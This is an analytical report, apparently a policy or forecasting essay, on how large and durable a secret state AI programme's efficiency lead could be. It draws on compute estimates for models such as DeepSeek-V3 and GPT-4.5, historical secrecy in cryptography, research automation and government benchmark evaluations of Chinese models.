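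The figure for R1 is fairly reliable because DeepSeek published the model and described its training. The figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and adds 1 to 30 per cent for reasoning training. On these estimates, the total for o1 is about 2.5 to 16 times that of R1.

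The compute estimate for GPT-4o is also somewhat circular, because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores. Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gives GPT-4o 3.8 × 10^25, based on the compute that other fairly efficient models needed for the same scores. If OpenAI's methods were better than theirs, the estimate would be too high, and OpenAI's advantage would be counted as extra compute. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. For DeepSeek-V2, a particularly efficient model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. If the GPT-4o estimate were too high by the same factor, the actual compute would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, only twice R1's.

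DeepSeek also had more time. It released V3, the base model for R1, in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. If efficiency at the frontier improves sixfold a year, seven months accounts for a factor of 2.8. That reduces a tenfold gap to between three and four times, and the gap disappears on the lower estimates for o1. This adjustment covers only the extra time. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that large-scale reasoning training worked, and it may have trained on some outputs of OpenAI's models. The comparison shows that a company with a fraction of the leader's compute can come close soon afterwards, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek's methods were ahead.

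### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at many tasks. OpenAI trained both, so the difference cannot come from a lasting advantage of one company over another.

In Epoch AI's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could give the same performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks that would have required more time, experiments and training data than the company had while competitors were catching up.

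GPT-4.5 may have disappointed OpenAI even before GPT-5 existed. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 for most uses. Both cost $2 per million input tokens, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5.

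In these years, the best model was often not the largest. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest models was growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was among the largest but did not clearly beat competitors' best models. The MIT study's series of frontier models ends with GPT-4.5 because it had the highest MMLU-Pro score among models without reasoning. If the series had ended with a reasoning model such as o3 or GPT-5, compute would have explained less of the rise.

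### What the spread implies for a secret programme

The figure of 61 is a poor upper bound on the efficiency multiplier m for a state programme training large models. It compares Nvidia and Microsoft with small developers, mostly on small models, but a hidden lead has to be measured against the best public methods. Most of the models behind the two highest estimates are open-weight, so they are already part of the public frontier. Among larger models, OpenAI's efficiency advantage over Microsoft is about 3 times, though the compute figures behind that estimate are doubtful. Comparing R1 with o1 gives a gap of 10 times at face value and much less after adjustment. This evidence fits a spread of several times between capable developers, with ten times possible after a sudden advance, better than it fits 61.

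Even companies with excellent staff train inefficient models, so a new state programme with little experience of large training runs could easily have m below 1, at least for its first models. An analyst who assumes that a secret programme must be ahead would overestimate it.

Published models are a selected sample of what developers train. Companies have little reason to release a model that is worse than their existing ones, so the least efficient large runs tend to stay out of the data. A state programme would have such failures too, so its average result would be worse than published models suggest. The best models may also be missing. Epoch AI points out that leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers, and a model used only internally does not appear on public leaderboards.

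Released models also account for only part of the compute. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Based on the cluster sizes, training times and chip prices that Epoch AI uses, the final run of GPT-4.5 accounted for between $130 million and $1.2 billion of that. Much of the rest went on experiments and unreleased models.

Release dates can mislead too. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 finished training around September 2024, five months before its release. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI used it in the meantime to help train other models. An outsider who compares models by release date treats such a model as newer than it is, and so underestimates how good its developer's methods were by the time of release. The delay ends when a commercial developer releases its product, but a state programme may never release anything.

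Commercial models also have to be cheap to run, so companies often make them smaller than the size that would make the best use of training compute. A state that wanted a few copies of the most capable model possible could train a larger one and get more from the same compute than published models do, without any secret method.

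## How large a lead a secret programme could build and keep

Research adds methods that nobody outside a programme has, and leakage turns those methods into public knowledge. A secret programme can also read everything its competitors publish, so it keeps up with the public frontier at little cost. Its hidden lead consists of its own methods, for as long as they stay private. If those methods multiply its efficiency by a factor of p each year, and each stays private for T years on average, the lead settles at

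m = p^T

For example, a programme that doubles its efficiency every year through its own discoveries, and keeps each one private for six months, ends up 1.4 times as efficient as the public frontier. If it keeps each one private for three years, it ends up 8 times as efficient after about three years. The formula assumes that savings multiply fully, but they often overlap, which would make the lead smaller.

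### How methods leave a programme

Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers. Epoch AI notes that they move in both directions between rich and poor developers, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, and from universities to the largest companies. Pay favours the leaders, with junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A state programme can forbid its staff to leave or talk, but the same restrictions make it harder to hire outsiders, who would bring other developers' methods.

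A thief with access to the right computers could take a whole training recipe at once. Such thefts are hard to date, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce them.

Methods also spread because copying takes much less effort than inventing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun contest and estimates that an original change took about eight times as much effort as an imported one for the same gain in speed. The estimate is rough, because METR used a language model to judge the effort behind each entry from the code and discussion.

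Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a method from very little information. By Epoch AI's count, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The team knew the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics presented their own system, RoseTTAFold. On the average accuracy score in a protein-prediction competition, RoseTTAFold reached about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 about 90. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute, although Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient of the two. The details the team lacked probably accounted for much of the remaining gap.

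Reasoning models spread at a similar speed. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but offers no firmer evidence.

These intervals start when the leader shows its result, so they underestimate a hidden lead. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and until the announcement its competitors did not know that large-scale reasoning training was worth the effort. Afterwards, they could concentrate their own work on it. A state programme that never releases or describes a model gives others no such signal.

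### The lag of open-weight models

The delay before open-weight models match closed ones is a rough measure of how fast AI capabilities spread. Epoch AI tracks this delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier calculated a lag of three months and 7 points.

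*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar figure using a different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each open model, it finds when a closed model first reached the same score. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The method can date only the levels that open models have already reached, so the 3.4 months do not show how long open models would need to get from 51 to 60.

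Public benchmarks probably make open models' lag look too short. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's average would give a lag of seven or eight months. Some of the difference may come from hosting companies configuring open models badly, which lowers their scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that any single figure hides which capabilities are behind. In coding, at least, the gap had become small enough to matter commercially by August 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

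The lag between leading and open models can overstate or understate how long training methods take to spread. Developers of open models usually have less compute than the leaders, so they may know how to build a model months before they can train it, which makes the lag too long. But they can also distil from the leaders' products and match a score without learning the methods behind it, which makes the lag too short. The lag is also measured from release to release, so it leaves out the time that the leader used its methods internally, which was probably about five months for GPT-4.5. Allowing for these errors, the methods behind a commercial model might plausibly stay private for between six months and a year, and a programme that sells nothing could keep its methods private for longer.

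### How openly developers publish in 2026

The public frontier depends on a few companies that release their best work. Releasing a model's weights, the parameters learned in training, reveals its size and architecture but not its data or most of its training settings. DeepSeek also described its methods, and several Chinese developers followed its example after R1. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

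Other companies have become less open. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba still releases most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and by April 2026 it showed signs of becoming more closed. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Meta later reportedly discussed dropping the open release of Llama 4 Behemoth, and press reports said its next generation of models would be closed. Meta then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss but few details of its training data. American developers of the strongest models publish little about how they train them, so much of what the public knows about training at scale comes from Chinese companies.

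This arrangement could end quickly. If DeepSeek and a few others stopped publishing, the public frontier would improve more slowly, and every developer with private methods would gain a larger lead over it without doing better research. A rival state could cause this by ordering its companies to stop publishing. Those companies would no longer learn from each other's publications, but they would still benefit from work published abroad.

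### What cryptography shows about state secrecy

Governments have kept scientific leads before, and participants have described two cases from cryptography in detail. At GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, a small group discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone, including him, thought this was impossible until he found a wartime Bell Telephone report. It proposed that the recipient of a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the callers shared no secret.

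In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could in principle be protected in a similar way, with the recipient taking part in the encryption, but he could not find a practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. In Cocks's method the recipient multiplies two large primes and sends the product to the sender, who uses it to encrypt the message. Decrypting the message requires the original primes, which are extremely hard to find from the product. Malcolm Williamson described a different scheme in January 1974 and later found a simpler way for two people to create a shared key.

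Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 without knowing of this work. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in April 1977 with RSA, which is almost the same as Cocks's method. Ellis worked at GCHQ and had an interest in claiming priority, but *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

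The other case concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that by 1974 he and his IBM colleagues knew a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference changes through the cipher. Comparing the two messages cancels out the unknown key at a crucial step, so the attacker can predict which differences are likely and work back to the key.

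IBM designed DES to resist differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the US National Security Agency, it kept the design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed the technique and weakened the American advantage in cryptography. Parts of the idea appeared in open work in 1988. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a weakened version of DES without revealing the method, which several papers described in 1990. One of them, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990), described an attack that could break a version with eight rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a personal computer. The full sixteen-round version held up well.

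| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| Practical method, now called RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3.5 years |
| Key exchange, now called Diffie–Hellman | Between 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to just under 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990, with parts in 1988 | About 16 years |

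An agency can hide that it had a lead long after the lead has ended. GCHQ did not officially disclose its discovery of public-key cryptography until 1997, about twenty years after the open publications, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In *Front doors and strong locks*, Hannigan, then director of GCHQ, released Ellis's original 1970 papers, 46 years after he wrote them. An analyst who hears that a state kept a discovery secret for decades should therefore ask when others made the same discovery.

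A programme that finds a method first may also fail to make full use of it. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics but missed its significance. He claims that its researchers did not see it as a way to solve key distribution and did not think of digital signatures. Ellis contradicts the claim about keys, saying that his work began with the armed forces' difficulty in managing them. He describes no use for signatures, but he also declines to discuss specific applications. He admits that GCHQ did not anticipate one major family of public schemes, which researchers later found to be weak.

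A state AI programme would have similar incentives to these groups. Ellis explains that professional cryptographers work in closed communities because their results are most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible. An AI company has to attract customers, investors and staff, who want to see results, whereas a state programme could stay silent. The DES case also shows that people can study and use a product for years without discovering the knowledge behind it. Researchers reconstructed some of the design criteria by analysing the cipher, but the central technique stayed out of the open literature until about 1990.

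The comparison also fails in other ways, most of which suggest that leads in AI would be shorter. Few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, but many people now look for better ways to train models. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI development. Almost nobody else was looking for what Ellis found, because it seemed impossible, whereas AI researchers already expect further efficiency gains.

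An efficiency lead usually combines many methods, which competitors can find one at a time. They can also close the gap with different methods that save as much compute. However, an outsider who thinks of a secret AI method may lack the chips to test it, whereas cryptographers could develop their ideas on paper.

The cases are a selected sample. Historians know about these leads because the people involved eventually described them. A lead that still exists would not appear in the table, and agencies have little reason to publicise one that lasted a few months. Given those limits, three or four years seems a reasonable upper estimate of how long, on average, a disciplined state programme could keep its methods secret. A single unusual idea might stay secret much longer.

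### How much compute inventors have used

Secrecy preserves a lead only if a programme has discoveries to protect. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute such discoveries take. He catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. For each improvement, he added up the estimated compute for every model trained in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of the hardware the researchers used.

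| Innovation | Operations used (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale signals | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute part of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

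Eight H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed could repeat all the training in the original Transformer paper in about three and a half hours. ZeRO shows why Barnett counted hardware separately. Its developers did not need to train a model to the end, because the method produces the same result as ordinary training, but they needed many chips to check that it ran well. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute in this sense.

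Among the others, the compute used in experiments grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have developed under various compute limits. They could have developed about half with only eight H100s, and also about half with no more total operations than it took to train GPT-2, around 10^21 FLOP. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that rival states under US export controls probably have enough hardware for current algorithmic research.

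His method overstates the effect of a limit in one respect, because it assumes researchers would not adapt. They could run their chips for longer, design smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones earlier. For example, eight H100s need less than four days to perform 10^21 operations, but could perform about a hundred times as many in a year.

But the catalogue also leaves out much of the compute used to invent new methods. It counts published experiments but omits the failed ideas that came before them and later tests in larger models. It covers only open models and pre-training, so it misses the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as reinforcement learning. The figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though they might have needed less.

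The upward trend may also make limits more effective over time. If it continues to 2028, the median innovation that uses significant compute would take about 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That is still a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025, so a state with enough chips to train a competitive model would have enough to reproduce research at that level.

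### Why companies spend so much on experiments

According to Epoch AI, frontier companies use most of their compute for experiments, far more than Barnett's figures seem to require. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with much less compute, also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy the leaders.

Much of this spending goes on finding out which ideas still work in large models. Scher cites experienced industry researchers who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Small experiments can also undervalue methods that work better at larger scale. A programme limited to a few dozen chips could therefore produce many candidate methods without knowing which ones to use in its main training run. Choosing the wrong ones could waste months and most of its compute.

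Small experiments still produce some useful results. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested methods that improve efficiency at all scales and found a combined gain of up to 3.5 times in small models. DeepSeek, the best-known example of a developer with limited hardware, is less encouraging for a programme with very little compute. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, it trained V3 in 2.8 million chip hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, and it was short of chips only by the standards of the largest American companies.

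The NanoGPT contest shows how much people can speed up training when they don't have to test at scale. Over two years, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR estimates that this took them about 1,650 hours, though many early entries only imported known methods. Ten of the 38 contributors produced 90 per cent of the improvement. Two of the most productive said they each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

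In that contest, however, an experiment is almost the same as the final run, so a contestant learns within minutes whether a change works. A frontier developer may learn whether an idea works in its largest model only after spending millions of dollars. At least one method invented for the contest, the optimiser Muon, is now widely used in larger models.

Published analyses disagree about how much a shortage of compute slows frontier research, and Scher points out that the answer is not publicly known. Companies may spend heavily on experiments because they need to, or because they can afford extra experiments that help only a little. Epoch AI adds that developers with less compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. It still thinks they are less likely to find major improvements than competitors with more compute, who developed the modern Transformer, scaling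 laws and reasoning models.

### What research effort could add up to

These limits allow a rough estimate of p, the factor by which a programme's own methods improve its efficiency each year. Suppose that efficiency at the public frontier improves sixfold a year, and that a programme's gains are proportional to its share of useful research. A programme that does a tenth as much useful research as all contributors to the public frontier combined would then have p = 6^0.1, or about 1.2.

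| Useful research, relative to the public field | Lead if methods stay private for 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 30 per cent | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 100 per cent | 2.4 | 6.0 | Over 200 |

There are about 10,000 relevant researchers in the world, so a programme of 1,000 good ones would be somewhere near the first row. To reach the last row, a state would have to do as much useful research as the whole public field, in secret. To reach the value above 200, it would also have to keep each method private for three years on average, and nothing in the recent history of AI suggests that a project of that size could keep secrets that long.

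The table simplifies by assuming proportional gains. Researchers find the easiest improvements first and often duplicate each other's work, so a small group that chooses different problems may do better than its share suggests. The table also assumes a steady flow of modest discoveries. A single change on the scale of the Transformer could give even a small programme a larger lead than almost any value shown.

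### Whether AI systems can replace scarce researchers

AI systems could increase a programme's research effort without more people, and developers already report large effects. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, according to METR, and Anthropic reports that the model increased the code they merged eightfold. METR advises caution with such estimates, because writing more code does not produce an equal increase in research. Only 4 of 18 people surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

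Later figures show faster adoption but not full automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models' ratings to estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, however, reports no sustained twofold acceleration.

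One explanation is that extra labour helps less when the compute for experiments stays the same. A simple model of research output R is

R = L^a × K^(1−a)

Here L is research labour, K is compute for experiments, and a measures how much labour matters. If labour and compute matter equally, a is 0.5, and a fourfold increase in labour doubles output. At a = 0.3, the same increase raises output by only about half. Staff may also have overestimated their productivity, so the evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

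METR tested how well AI agents improve training methods on their own. It gave several models the March 2026 record from the NanoGPT contest, access to 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50 to 60 per cent of those gains came from changes worth adopting. METR could not confirm any gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. METR attributes some of this to an inefficient set-up, but the high share still suggests that automated research can use up a programme's chip time faster than human research does.

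Newer models achieved much larger gains from an easier starting point. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to improve a small training program in up to 100 ten-minute experiments on a single chip. With one set-up, Claude Opus 5 reduced the text needed to reach the required quality from 399 million tokens to 152 million. The required quality was slightly below that of the starting program, which made the task easier. The researchers then let an agent combine discoveries from separate searches and trained the resulting model for an hour. It reached a loss of 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program after the same amount of compute. The improvements therefore held in a run six times as long, although the resulting model was still very far from a frontier model.

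The two experiments probably had different results more because of how much people had already improved the starting program than because of the newer models. Human contestants had spent two years on the NanoGPT record, while the program in *Auto-Research Arena* had more obvious improvements left to find. If so, AI agents are currently better at making a weak training recipe good than at improving an excellent one. A state programme that has fallen behind the public frontier could use agents to close some of the gap, but these results are weak evidence that agents would put it far ahead.

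Access to the best models would also be a problem for a secret programme. Using a foreign company's model would send the programme's ideas through that company's servers. The programme could run open-weight models on its own chips, but these are months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI expects that companies with the best models and the most compute to run them may increasingly speed up their own research relative to competitors. A state with access to a leading domestic developer could avoid this disadvantage.

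Automation could also help a programme keep its discoveries secret. A project with fewer human researchers has fewer people who can resign, talk or take a method to another employer, and Scher notes that AI systems are harder to detect than human researchers. But the same tools also help outsiders find the same methods independently. Chen and colleagues published their code, and many of their agents' 32 findings resembled methods that human researchers were already studying.

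## What a rival's models and public traces reveal

A model that outsiders can test gives the most direct evidence of its developer's efficiency. An analyst measures its capability, estimates its training compute, and works out how much compute a reference method would have needed for the same score. The MIT regression of MMLU-Pro scores on compute can serve as the reference. Tenfold more compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds there, so a model that beats its predicted log-odds by Δ has an efficiency multiplier of

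m = 10^(Δ / 0.79)

### A worked example with DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has a corrected score of 73.2 per cent, which is 1.00 in log-odds. If the compute formula counts only the parameters active for each token, V3 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 10^24.54. For a small developer with that much compute in the last period of the data, the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report give

−21.10 + 0.789 × 24.54 + 0.69 = −1.05

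This corresponds to a score of 26 per cent. V3 beats the prediction by 2.05, so the multiplier m is about 400. The study's own compute figure for V3 is 18 times higher and would give an m of only 22. Any error in the compute estimate changes the multiplier by the same factor.

Most of V3's multiplier of 400, which would be alarming in a rival, comes from the choice of reference. The multiplier implies effective compute of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5. No small developer has trained a model at that scale, so the reference curve is an extrapolation there. Meta's Llama 2 70B already has a multiplier of 60 against the small developers of its own period. Dividing 400 by 60 compares V3 with a recipe that started level with Llama 2 70B and then improved at the rate shared by the whole field.

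| Reference method | Compute assumed for V3 (FLOP) | V3's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers, same period | 6.3 × 10^25 | 22 |
| Small developers, same period | 3.5 × 10^24 | 400 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 50 |
| Llama 2 70B plus shared progress | 3.5 × 10^24 | 7 |

The last row comes closest to a comparison with a capable competitor, but its multiplier of 7 still depends on the regression slope, which has a standard error of 0.19. If the true slope were one standard error higher or lower, the multiplier would be 3.4 or 19.

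### How noisy a single model is

Even among models from the same large developer, the regression leaves a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose these leftover differences are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The two percentiles are then 2.56 standard deviations apart, so

σ = ln 41 / 2.56 = 1.45

and e^1.45 is about 4.3. A multiplier from one model therefore has a one-sigma error of 4.3 times in either direction as an estimate of its developer's usual efficiency. The 95 per cent range extends 17 times either way.

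A comparison between two models combines the errors in both estimates, which raises the one-sigma error to a factor of 7.8. DeepSeek-V3's multiplier of 7 over the improved Llama recipe is therefore within one sigma of no difference in efficiency. V3 may well be efficient, but its score alone is weak evidence about how efficient DeepSeek's next model will be.

Averaging reduces the error to a factor of 2.1 with four independent models and 1.4 with sixteen. But one developer's models share data and code, so their errors are correlated and averaging helps less.

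Estimating a developer's efficiency from its most impressive model makes the estimate too high. If a developer has four models that differ only by chance, the best-looking one will typically appear about 4.4 times more efficient than the developer's average. Analysts are most likely to study a foreign model when it has surprised them, so this bias probably affects many estimates.

### What weights, speed and price reveal about size

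Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters and see how they are arranged. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 expert networks, of which it uses 16 at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. If all the parameters belonged to experts, the model would use 50 billion for each token. The true number is somewhat higher because some parts of such a model process every token. An outsider who put the full 2.8 trillion into the compute formula could overestimate training compute by a factor of up to 56.

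With 50 billion active parameters, K3 would need 3 × 10^23 FLOP for each trillion training tokens. An analyst cannot tell from the weights how many tokens Moonshot used. If the analyst can only narrow the number to between 15 and 60 trillion, both compute and m are uncertain by a factor of four before anyone runs a test.

Technical reports sometimes fill this gap, as DeepSeek's did for V3, and they can also contain claims about efficiency. Moonshot, for example, says two architectural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at scaling as Kimi K2. The claim is useful because it comes with a reference method, but Moonshot is describing its own product. By describing the changes, Moonshot also added them to the public frontier.

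A closed model's speed gives a rough upper limit on its size. To write a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. A server with eight H100 chips can read about 27 terabytes a second. If it writes 100 tokens a second for one user, it can read at most 270 gigabytes per token, which is 270 billion parameters at one byte each. Epoch AI used speed to estimate the size of OpenAI's "mini" models.

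The limit is loose because outsiders rarely know how many chips a company uses for each copy of a model. A company can also have a small model draft several tokens and let the large one check them together, which makes the large model look smaller than it is. A busy server makes a model look larger. Speed also reveals little about parameters that are inactive for a given token.

Prices are harder to interpret. In spring 2026, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million input tokens for V4 Pro, while OpenAI charged $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar capability. For output tokens, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million and OpenAI charged $4.50. DeepSeek's model looks more than twice as large as OpenAI's based on input prices, but smaller based on output prices. Companies also set prices to win customers, and prices reflect the cost of running a model rather than training it.

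The largest gap in this evidence is the training data, which open weights do not reveal and developers usually describe only in general terms. Colville writes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber-related data from one model's training data, but that does not show how Moonshot chose or wrote the rest. In the experiment with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, data contributed more than model recipes, so outsiders may know least about the most valuable part of a rival's method.

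### US government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese models on its own servers. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose nine benchmarks in five fields before seeing the results. Two of them used non-public questions. CAISI downloaded the weights, followed DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. It also limited how many tokens each model could use on programming and hacking tasks.

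CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, one that gives every question the same steepness. On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. The table also includes results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

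| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
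| OTIS-AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 | – |

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. V4 Pro's combined score is 460 points below GPT-5.5's, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. CAISI puts V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with models released only two months earlier.

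An analyst can convert these lags into effective compute. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold. An eight-month lag then means about ten times less effective compute, and a two-month lag 1.8 times less. Relying on DeepSeek's benchmarks would therefore raise the estimate of its multiplier by a factor of five or six. CAISI gives no training compute for V4 Pro. If DeepSeek used a tenth of the leader's compute, an eight-month lag would imply that the two companies are about equally efficient.

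CAISI judges GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a six-month lag, compared with the 3.4 months yaroslavvb calculated from a public index. The difference is consistent with the earlier finding that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The easiest benchmarks in the table no longer distinguish the models, and CAISI now classes MMLU-Pro as a historical benchmark. When scores are close to 100 per cent, small errors in them change the estimated multiplier far too much. In the MIT regression, one extra percentage point raises the multiplier by 16 per cent for a model that scores 73 per cent, but doubles it for one that scores 95 per cent.

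Test conditions also affect the results. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI also tested American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide their abilities. A government testing a foreign rival's closed model could not normally do this and might underestimate the model.

A model's capability can also vary greatly between subjects. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 beat leading American models in front-end coding on Arena, a site that compares models. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in hacking. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on 41 browser weaknesses, while the leading American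 models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the best American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

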